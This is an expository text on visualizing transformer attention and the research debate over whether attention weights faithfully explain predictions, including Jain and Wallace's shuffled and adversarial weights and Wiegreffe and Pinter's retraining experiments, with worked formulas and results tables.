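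Bycroft's LLM Visualization instead guides users through the whole architecture in 3D, and rightly shows attention as one step among others. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *Transformer Explainer* that it does not accept users' own text and presents the mathematical details all at once, which may overwhelm beginners. They had reasons to look for faults, since they built a competing tool that runs GPT-2 in the browser. But users do need to change the sentence to find out which parts of the picture depend on it.

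The table compares the materials that draw attention weights between words.

| Material | Weights | Heads shown | Sentences | Values and MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Trained translation model | A few from one layer | Authors' choice | In the text only |
| *The Illustrated Transformer* | Trained translation model | One, two, then eight from one layer | Author's choice | In separate diagrams and text |
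| BertViz (Vig) | Live model | Any in one layer, or all as thumbnails | User's choice | Neither |
| exBERT (Hoover and colleagues) | Live model | Any in one layer, separately or added up | User's choice | Values indirectly, through the search |
| Ribalta and Vázquez | Trained translation model, saved data | Average of one layer | Fixed list | In separate diagrams and text |
| AttentionViz (Yeh and colleagues) | Trained models, saved data | All 144 | 200 at random per dataset | Neither |
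| 3Blue1Brown video | Invented | One, with others later | Invented | Values explained, MLPs mentioned |

### Misreadings the pictures invite

Five misreadings seem likely. They are inferences from the pictures and captions, and the materials don't measure how many learners actually make them.

Thick lines and bright squares suggest that words with large weights are important. *The Illustrated Transformer* encourages this reading by describing small weights as a way to "drown-out irrelevant words". A researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues thought that visualizing attention could reveal when a model is "looking at the wrong thing", which assumes that the model relies on whatever has a large weight. Yet the people who make these pictures often discount the largest weights. Ribalta and Vázquez deleted them, AttentionViz lets users hide them, and Vig describes the heavy weights on GPT-2's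 first token as probably "null attention", meaning that the head has found nothing to attend to. Researchers now call such positions attention sinks. Since the largest weights in a picture can be meaningless, readers need a reason other than size to treat the next largest as meaningful.

As with the labeled cells in the 2016 Distill article, readers can mistake a line to "animal" for a line to the word itself, when it leads to a vector at that word's position. That vector can change a lot between layers while the label stays the same. In Hoover and colleagues' example, the closest matches for a blanked-out word's vector were punctuation marks and words like "the" at layer 1, but mainly verbs by layer 6.

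People may also mistake one attention head for the whole model. The single line from "it" to "animal" encourages this mistake most, but teachers who have good reasons to begin with one head encourage it too. The same article also shows a second head, which puts its weight on "tired", and this is the best correction in any of these materials.

Another likely mistake is to think that transformers consist only of attention. *Attention Is All You Need* can encourage this through its title and its abstract, which describes the transformer as "based solely on attention mechanisms". Vaswani and colleagues meant that it had no recurrence or convolutions, and their diagram includes the feed-forward layers. But someone who learns about transformers from BertViz or AttentionViz could use them for weeks without seeing those layers. Sanderson's figure of one third for attention's share of GPT-3's parameters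 quickly corrects the mistake.

Finally, the pictures can make attention seem like human concentration. Clawdemy's online lesson *Inside the transformer* opens with the sentence about the tired animal. It describes how the "reading brain" connects "it" to "animal" without effort, and says it will explain how a transformer "does the same thing". The comparison works here because somebody chose a sentence that suits it. It works less well for the GPT-2 head whose weights fade with distance almost regardless of the words, or for a BERT head that Hoover and colleagues found attending to the next word in 50 out of 50 matches. People don't read this way, and a teacher who showed one of these heads beside the famous one would make the comparison much harder to believe.

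## Experiments that change the weights of a trained model

Researchers can test whether a bright square marks an important word by changing the attention weights and seeing whether the output changes. Two teams did this independently in 2019. The better-known paper is *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally evaluated the assumption that words with large attention weights are responsible for a model's output. Wallace had earlier presented attention as a way to make models interpretable.

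Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should correlate with feature-importance scores, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. If very different weights give the same prediction, their heatmap is as plausible an explanation as the original.

### The models and the texts

Most of the models were simpler than the 2014 translation network. A recurrent encoder again produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word, and one attention step gives it a weight $\alpha_t$. A final layer with parameters $\theta$ turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

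$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

For a choice between two classes, $\sigma$ converts the score in the brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. The network makes one prediction per text, so it has one row of weights, which people usually draw by shading the words. Jain and Wallace also tried a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its neighbors, and an "average" encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately.

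They trained models to classify film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news items and hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words. Other models answered questions about a passage or decided whether one sentence follows from another. They left out translation because they thought interpretability mattered more in classification, so their results don't directly concern the 2014 translation grids.

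### Correlation with importance scores

Jain and Wallace used two importance scores. The first was the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, called leave-one-out, was how much the output changed when they deleted a word and ran the whole network again.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For every pair of words, this measure checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ pairs are in the opposite order and there are $n$ words without ties, then

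$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For example, three words with attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 might have importance scores of 5, 1 and 3. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

For negative reviews from IMDB, a film website, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.44 with the recurrent encoder and 0.67 with the average encoder. If there are no ties, about 72% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings with the recurrent encoder, and about 84% with the average encoder. The recurrent encoder had much lower correlations on other tasks, such as 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, and −0.02 for questions that require combining two facts from a story.

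The two importance scores correlated more strongly with each other than with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and Wallace did not treat either score as ground truth, and they admitted that how strong the correlation "should" be is subjective.

The difference between encoders suggests that much of the trouble comes from mixing words together before the attention step. With the average encoder, $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, so the gradient of the score for that word is

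$$\alpha_t \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the word's input. The attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so some of the high correlation is simply built in. A recurrent encoder lets the word affect every hidden state, and the gradient becomes a sum over all positions:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

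The word "waste" can influence the prediction through the hidden state at "time", even if the weight at its own position is near zero. The labeled cells in the 2016 Distill article are therefore a problem, because readers can mistake the hidden state at a position for the word itself. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) cites related work that made attention-based explanations more faithful by addressing this mixing.

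Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, repeated the correlation experiment and found an even lower average Kendall's tau of 0.24 for negative IMDB reviews. But they thought that computing tau over all words was too strict. It counts the order of words like "the" and "of", whereas people usually read a heatmap to find the few most important words.

Researchers replaced softmax with a function that sets many weights to exactly zero, then calculated correlations using only the words with nonzero weights. When a small network computed the attention scores, as in the 2014 design, average correlations were between 0.72 and 0.91, compared with 0.21 to 0.34 over all words in the same models. The result did not carry over well to dot-product attention, where the correlation for positive sentences from film reviews was close to zero. This is a limited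 defense of heatmaps, because a reader cannot tell from a heatmap which kind of attention produced it.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

To test the other property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and final layer fixed and substituted new attention weights. They started by shuffling the weights of each text at random 100 times. They measured the change in the output by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the class probabilities:

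$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

If the probabilities of two classes go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15, the distance is 0.05.

The median change was small for many texts, including texts where a single word originally had most of the weight. But when a model predicted from a discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes a lot when those words lose their weight. A heatmap of those summaries might be a decent guide to what the model relied on.

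Their best-known experiment was a search for "adversarial" attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. They allowed the output to move by 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. To measure how different two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two:

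$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \beta_t}{2}$$

It is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both sets.

In one review in the paper, a viewer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave or sleep, and calls the film "a waste of time". The original heatmap highlights "waste", and the model's output is 0.01, which is strongly negative. The search found attention weights that highlight "was" instead, and the output is still 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A reader would probably conclude from the original heatmap that the model had understood the review, and from the other that it was broken.

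The search often found alternatives close to the maximum of 0.69. Very concentrated weights were only slightly harder to replace than spread-out ones. Diabetes was again an exception, since the search found few such alternatives for patients the model classified as diabetic.

### Why alternatives are easy to find

The final layer does not receive the weights themselves, only a weighted sum. Each hidden state therefore contributes one number to the score, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and the attention weights average these numbers. Suppose that three hidden states contribute 2, 2 and −1. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is

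0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7

With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it is also 1.7. The heatmaps highlight different words, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is about 0.31, but the prediction is identical.

Longer texts make this much easier. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and its weights can vary in 177 independent directions without changing the score, as long as none becomes negative. A recurrent encoder probably helps too, since it can spread evidence of a negative opinion over many hidden states. Confident predictions also let the score itself change more. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, but any score below about −3.9 keeps the output within the permitted 0.01 of its original value.

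In the three-word example, the alternative shows that the model did not need to put its weight on the first word to reach its prediction. It does not show that the original heatmap was wrong about the calculation, because the first hidden state did supply 1.6 of the 1.7. The weights still affect the prediction. If the third word had a weight of 0.8 and the others had 0.1 each, the score would be −0.4, and the model would choose the other class.

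Jain and Wallace acknowledged that several explanations might be right at once, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them. They also acknowledged that a trained attention step might be unlikely ever to produce the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter developed this objection later that year by retraining models. It has some force, because the substituted weights come from outside the model. But someone who says that a model classified a review as negative because it attended to "waste" is also claiming something about what would have happened if it had attended to other words, and the experiment is relevant to that claim.

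### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether attention weights identify important hidden states among those that the attention step receives, not whether they identify important words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different class.

The toy example shows how removing the hidden state with the most weight can leave a decision unchanged. The three hidden states have contributions of 2, 2 and −1 and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing the first leaves the other two with weights of 0.5 each. The score falls from 1.7 to 0.5 but stays positive, which keeps the decision the same.

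Serrano and Smith trained models to sort questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of film, product and business reviews. In models that used attention twice, over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences, they changed only the weights on sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the class probabilities more than removing a random sentence. When it didn't, the two sentences tended to have almost equal weights. These results give some support to the usual reading of a heatmap.

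But the effects were often tiny. In roughly 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision, even though documents typically had no more than ten sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that documents often repeat the evidence. For example, several sentences in a question about sports may each be enough to identify its topic.

They then removed hidden states one after another until the decision changed. A good importance ranking should achieve this quickly, so they compared four orders of removal:

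- from the largest attention weight to the smallest
- at random
- by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- by that gradient multiplied by the weight

Removing items in order of attention often worked better than removing them in random order, but clearly worse than following the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

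The likely reason is that a hidden state's effect on the decision depends on what it contributes as well as on its attention weight. A hidden state can have a large weight but contribute about the same as the average of the others, so removing it changes almost nothing. The gradient takes the contribution into account. Serrano and Smith did not claim, or need to claim, that the gradient gives the best possible ranking, because any smaller set that changes the decision shows that ranking by attention failed to find it.

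In many models, the decision changed only after a large share of the hidden states was removed. When the attention covered hundreds of words, the set of removed states was too large to be a useful explanation, even if it was correct.

The kind of encoder again made a large difference. Decisions lasted longest in models with a recurrent encoder. They changed much sooner in models with convolutions that reached at most two words to either side, and sooner still in models with no encoder to mix the words. In the models without an encoder, attention weights were about as good a guide as gradients, or better. The effect of mixing is the most convincing result of the 2019 experiments, because both teams found it independently with different tests.

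Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. This conclusion describes both teams' results better than the title *Attention is not Explanation* does.

### Sentence pairs and translation

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that text classification was a poor test of attention because models hardly need attention for it. They trained some models with every attention weight fixed at the same value, and trained others with ordinary attention and then shuffled the attention weights. The table gives BLEU for translation and accuracy in percent for the other tasks. All of these models computed attention scores as in the 2014 design.

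| Task | Ordinary attention | Trained and tested with equal weights | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Questions about a short story, one fact needed (bAbI) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
| Translation, English–German (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

If a model performs almost as well without its learned attention weights, it's not surprising that shuffling them has little effect. The results for the other tasks are very different. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights can be interpreted when they depend on something besides the text they are applied to, such as a question or the translation so far.

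They explain the film-review result by calling attention in single-text tasks a "gating unit", a component that turns parts of a signal up or down according to the signal itself. They conclude that the weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. This is too strong, because a gate that lets "waste" through and blocks "the" would still provide some information about which words the model used. The experimental results are better evidence for their conclusion than the description of attention as a gate.

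The sentence-pair result also has a simpler explanation. To decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, the model used a summary of the second to compute attention weights over the first. As Vashishth and colleagues describe it, the final classifier received only the weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence could affect the answer only through the attention weights. When the weights were all equal, the classifier received no information about the second sentence, and the accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would achieve.

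In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) used a recurrent model whose classifier received summaries of both sentences. Its accuracy on the same dataset was 80.7% with learned attention weights and 80.4% with equal weights. How much a model relies on attention therefore depends on its architecture as well as the task, because other parts of the network can carry the same information.

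The translation result is more informative. With equal weights, the decoder can still produce something from its own hidden state and the previous word, but it loses about a third of its score. This suggests that the weights in the 2014 grids matter to the output. It does not show that a bright square identifies the source word responsible, since the encoder's hidden states also mix information from several words.

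Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the words seemed relevant for 84% of film reviews. With shuffled weights, the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, but for most of those the top three words were irrelevant. On questions about stories, shuffling reduced correct answers from 98% to 24%. A film review's heatmap can therefore look sensible even if the model would have given the same answer with shuffled weights.

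### When importance scores disagree with each other

If attention and gradients rank words differently, the correlation experiments cannot show which ranking is wrong, even with more data. The experiments may also measure different things, since deleting a word is a much larger change than the one a gradient describes.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues examined this problem using five newer importance methods. LIME repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple model to the results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for those two inputs. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively. Neely and colleagues tested the methods on recurrent models and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT, using 500 examples from each of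 five datasets.

For the recurrent models, attention had an average correlation of 0.18 with the other methods. The other methods averaged 0.43 with one another, excluding pairs in which one method builds on the other. For DistilBERT, attention averaged 0.17 with the other methods, which averaged only 0.11 with one another. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods, the standard used in 2019, is a bad one. By that standard, attention would be a slightly better explanation of DistilBERT than methods designed for the purpose. Several different rankings could be faithful, and even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had an average correlation of only 0.28 across the two kinds of model.

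The objection is much stronger for transformers than for the recurrent models that Jain and Wallace tested. For a recurrent model on IMDB reviews, LIME, which deletes words, and Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients, had a correlation of 0.65. Attention correlated with them at only 0.20 and 0.22. More suspicion of attention is reasonable when two such different methods largely agree with each other but not with attention.

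*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, gives an example of how rank correlation can mislead. It shows heatmaps from the different methods for one sentence of a film review. The maps look rather similar, and nearly all of them highlight "technically", but the average Kendall's tau is 0.01 because the methods order the remaining words differently. This supports the point about the brightest words that Neely and Schouten made as students.

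In the 2021 version, they told practitioners to use established diagnostic tests of explanations. In the 2022 version, they suggested trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition, possibly along with such tests. The 2021 advice is better because checking against intuition measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Results on transformers

Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, used models from 2019 or earlier, none of which was a transformer. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) makes the same point about early work on attention weights. Yet people still cite the 2019 results in discussions of transformers. For example, the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) calls Jain and Wallace's work a "pivotal critique" in its section on visualizing transformer attention.

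The experiments are hard even to repeat on a transformer, which has many heads and layers instead of one row of weights. According to *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), transformers provide no single way to convert attention into an importance score. For DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per token. Rollout assumes that attention weights alone determine how the layers mix information from different tokens. A low correlation could therefore reflect a problem with rollout rather than with the weights.

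Shuffling attention weights does more damage in transformers than in recurrent models. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of BERT and of a translation transformer in more and more layers. Performance dropped substantially on all three kinds of task, including classifying single texts, where recurrent models had barely needed attention. In the translation model, shuffling the attention from the decoder to the source sentence was among the most harmful changes, because it nearly cut the decoder off from the encoder's information.

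Later work makes it doubtful that transformers depend on the detailed pattern of weights for each sentence. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights in several pretrained transformers with constant weights averaged over many inputs. The models lost only 8% of their performance on average across six tasks. Replacing half of the attention grids this way reduced performance little or not at all. Better models lost more than weaker ones, so the 8% figure may not hold for today's much stronger models.

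The two results are compatible because an average over many texts can preserve patterns that recur across them, such as attending to the next word, whereas shuffling destroys these patterns. A striking pattern in an attention map may therefore have little to do with the particular sentence. A simple check would be to compare the map with the same head's average over many other sentences.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) provides the most encouraging evidence. It trains a simple model to estimate, from attention weights, how a language model's output would change if parts of the input were missing. This works about as well as a method that takes far more computation and has to remove parts of the input again for every new example.

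Attention weights in language models therefore do contain useful information about which tokens are important, but extracting it requires a model trained for the purpose, rather than picking out the brightest words in one head's heatmap. The method also cannot account for interactions between tokens, such as two clues that matter only together. Attention also helps to produce probabilities for every possible next word, not just the one that appears. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, some words may be highlighted because of "dog", even though the text says "cat".

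## Experiments that retrain the model, and the dispute over the word "explanation"

Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights for a film review but left the rest of the network unchanged. No trained model had produced the new weights, and perhaps none ever would. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) tried to train a model that would produce them. They were convinced by the experiments showing that attention weights correlate only weakly with importance scores, and criticized only the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights.

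Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace failed to rule attention out as an explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention is one. In University of Cambridge slides titled *Attention is not not explanation*, Nagappan compares this to apophatic theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not.

### Weights that no model produced

Training adjusts the parameters that produce a model's attention weights together with all its other parameters, so the parts of the network depend on each other, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out. Replacing the weights by hand breaks the link between the words and the weights, and that link was the reason for thinking that the weights might explain something.

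Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights separately for each text. The search might move the weight from "waste" to "was" in one review and from "superb" to "the" in another. There may be no single set of parameters that produces both heatmaps and still classifies the other 4,000 or so test reviews correctly, in which case the alternative heatmaps don't belong to any model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only one. Attention scores, they write, provide "an explanation; not the explanation". They were not surprised that alternative explanations exist when a model reduces a long review to one number. It was harder to shuffle the weights without changing the output when the model had to choose among many possible answers to questions about CNN news articles.

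This objection is harder to settle by experiment. If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", either word would justify a negative verdict, so two different heatmaps could each show a real reason. But the alternative heatmap that Jain and Wallace printed highlights "was". Unless the hidden state at "was" had picked up evidence from the surrounding words, this looks more like a by-product of the arithmetic than a second reason.

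### Equal weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter used six of the two-class tasks from the earlier paper, with the same kind of recurrent network. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true positives that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They began by training models whose attention weights were always equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in discharge summaries, from 0.938 to 0.899 for telling chronic from acute anemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB film reviews. It barely fell on the other tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 for AG News articles, from 0.942 to 0.934 for newsgroup posts, and from 0.831 to 0.822 for SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They write that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they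 dropped the AG News and newsgroup datasets but kept SST as a borderline case.

This weakens some of the earlier paper's evidence, because one of its lowest correlations came from the newsgroup posts, where attention barely helped the model.

But the comparison tests what a task requires, and a trained model may use more than that. When Vashishth and colleagues tested models on film reviews, shuffling a model's learned weights hurt performance more than training with equal weights did. The model depended on its learned weights even though the task didn't require them. Training with equal weights is therefore a good way to choose tasks for an experiment, but it doesn't show whether a particular model's heatmap is faithful.

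Another problem is that nobody had measured how much attention weights normally vary between training runs. Training starts from random parameter values set by a number called a seed, so runs with different seeds give slightly different models even on the same data. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and compared their attention weights with the original's. The weights were surprisingly stable for SST. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less impressive. A summary may also contain no particular word that shows the absence of diabetes, so there is no obvious word to give a high weight.

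The seed result doesn't clearly favor either side. If eight equally good models highlight eight different sets of words, a doctor who wants to know which words in the summary are evidence against diabetes will learn little from any one heatmap. In their conference slides for *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that attention weights might be bad for explanation if trained models can give similar predictions with different weights. But the eight models may work differently, and each heatmap could be faithful to its own model.

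### Lending the weights to a simpler network

In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter take the attention weights from the recurrent model and use them in a simpler network. This network transforms each word's vector separately, without access to the neighboring words, and then takes a weighted sum. The researchers fix the weights for each text in advance, in both training and testing. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too.

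The table gives F1 scores for the word-by-word network with four sources of weights. The "adversary" is a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend differently from the original.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
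| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the network performed better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, about the same as the full recurrent model. With the adversary's weights it scored 0.700, little better than the roughly 0.67 it would get by calling every review positive. These results are good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary.

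These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode a measure of token importance "which is not model-dependent", but a faithful explanation has to depend on the model. Suppose people highlighted the important words in each review by hand, and a researcher used their highlights as the fixed weights. The word-by-word network would probably do well, but the highlights would contain no information about how the recurrent model reached its answers, because the people had never seen the model.

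A heatmap could also fail the test and still be faithful. Take a review that reads "not good". The recurrent model might put nearly all its weight on the hidden state at "good", which also carries information from "not", and correctly predict a negative review. The map would accurately show where the model's evidence was. But the word-by-word network, given the same weights, would receive almost nothing but "good" and could wrongly predict a positive review.

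The weights can also carry information about context. If a review reads "I expected it to be bad but it was good", the two opinion words cancel out for a network that processes each word separately. A recurrent model that uses the whole sentence may put its weight on "good", and the simpler network then gets the right answer from those weights. Part of the simpler network's high score may therefore come from the recurrent model's use of context.

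The result for anemia does not fit the pattern. The adversary's weights scored 0.932, and the original's scored 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter had said that real alternatives should be equally useful as guides, so by their standard this adversary found one.

They offer an explanation in a footnote. The anemia data contain more positive cases than negative ones, and the positive summaries tend to contain a few telltale words, which would make it hard for an adversary to find other weights that work. The anemia adversary therefore stayed closer to the original than the adversaries on the other tasks did, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61. This is possible, but the gap is small, and a divergence of 0.58 is still large. In a text of two words, it means that one map puts 97.5% of its weight on one word and the other puts 97.5% on the other word.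 Nobody tested the explanation, for example by training the anemia adversary to a divergence above 0.61 and giving its weights to another model again.

### Training a whole model to attend differently

To make the adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model on two aims at once. For each text, the new model $a$ should give nearly the same output as the original model $b$, with attention weights as different as possible. They put both aims into one loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

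$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

TVD is the total variation distance between the outputs, as in the shuffling experiments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) grows as the new attention weights move away from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much KL counts in the loss. If the original weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the new ones are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, KL is 0.7 × ln 8, or about 1.46. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the KL term lowers the loss by about 0.0015, so for that text alone, changing the weights reduces the total loss only if TVD is less than about 0.0015.

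This answers the objection about detached weights, because the adversary computes its own weights with one set of parameters for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it with many values of $\lambda$. The table shows the adversary with the best F1 score among those whose average divergence from the original was at least 0.4. For comparison, the table includes a "copy", which they trained with $\lambda$ at zero, only to imitate the original's outputs.

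| Task | F1, original | F1, adversary | Change in output, copy | Change in output, adversary | Divergence of weights, copy | Divergence of weights, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.405 |

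The adversaries were about as accurate as the originals. On three of the tasks, most of the change in their outputs seems to come from training a second model, since the copies' outputs changed almost as much. On film reviews, for instance, the very different attention weights added only 0.003 to the change. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that similar predictions can come with different heatmaps, even when the weights belong to a properly trained model.

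The copies' loss did not reward similar attention, yet their attention weights ended up close to the original's. A model that learns these predictions in the ordinary way seems to develop similar heatmaps, although quite different ones would also have worked.

How well the adversary performed with divergent weights depended on the task. For film reviews, it reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905. For diabetes, it reached a divergence of 0.646, but its F1 score fell to 0.690, below that of the model with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in output against the divergence. According to their slides, if the output changes quickly as the weights diverge, the weights are hard to manipulate, which supports using them as faithful explanations. Most of the curves rose slowly. The clearest exception was for patients with diabetes, for whom Jain and Wallace had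 rarely found adversarial weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the slow curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the extent of the effect in the earlier paper "a considerable exaggeration". Their example is the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", where the earlier method moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. The criticism is fair for diabetes but overstated for film reviews, because a divergence of 0.615 is already near the maximum of 0.69, and a person comparing the two heatmaps would see little in common.

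An adversary with different attention shows that the predictions don't determine the heatmap, but not that the original model's heatmap is wrong about that model. Similarly, two programs can add up the same table of numbers, one by rows and the other by columns. Their totals always agree, but a faithful description of the first program would be wrong about the second. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) associate this kind of test with a "model assumption" that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified. The two programs are a counterexample to this assumption, which is roughly that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

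### What each side meant by "explanation"

Jain and Wallace asked whether words with large attention weights are responsible for the output. In an earlier version of their paper, they write that the words "waste" and "was"
 "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for one prediction. Its paragraph on limitations covers only the choice of attention variants and tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections in a blog post. Jain and Wallace took an active part in the online discussion that followed, then uploaded a revised version of their paper, which Wiegreffe and Pinter credit with addressing some of the issues. The revision is about "faithful" explanation. It also contains the two concessions, that several explanations can be right at once and that trained attention is unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. The title stayed the same, although its claim is much broader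 than the revised text supports.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish several meanings of "explanation". Some researchers use "explainability" for any plausible account of a decision, much like the reasons people give for their past actions. On this meaning, a second plausible heatmap does not discredit the first, and researchers should judge heatmaps by asking people about them, but neither pair of researchers did this. A more demanding meaning requires that people understand how the inputs lead to the output, as they can with the coefficients of a linear regression. A third meaning is "transparency", where some part of a model corresponds to something people can understand. Attention is transparent to some degree because it is an easily understood weighting of hidden states.

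Wiegreffe and Pinter largely agree with Jain and Wallace when "explanation" has its more demanding meaning. They write that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention analysis has not captured how the inputs lead to the output. Given their own results, they think anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights should be cautious. The two pairs of researchers therefore disagree much less than their papers' titles suggest, mainly over how easily one can find alternative weights and how much the weights' usefulness should count in their favor.

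Bibal and colleagues summarize the dispute using two criteria. Both pairs accepted consistency, the requirement that attention agree with other importance measures, but they disagreed over exclusivity, the requirement that there be only one explanation. Treating consistency as uncontroversial turned out to be a mistake, because Neely and colleagues later showed that the other measures agree poorly with one another.

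The slides summarize Wiegreffe and Pinter's position as three requirements for faithful attention weights: the model should need them, they should be hard to manipulate, and they should work out of context. The "not good" example is a reason to doubt the third. The other two are sensible, but weights could meet both and still give a misleading picture of the words, because the hidden states mix words together.

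In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn that this mixing can make heatmaps misleading. They give the example of a system that predicts rain on the basis that the god of thunder is angry. An explanation that reported this would be faithful but not plausible, and the designer would urgently need to know it.

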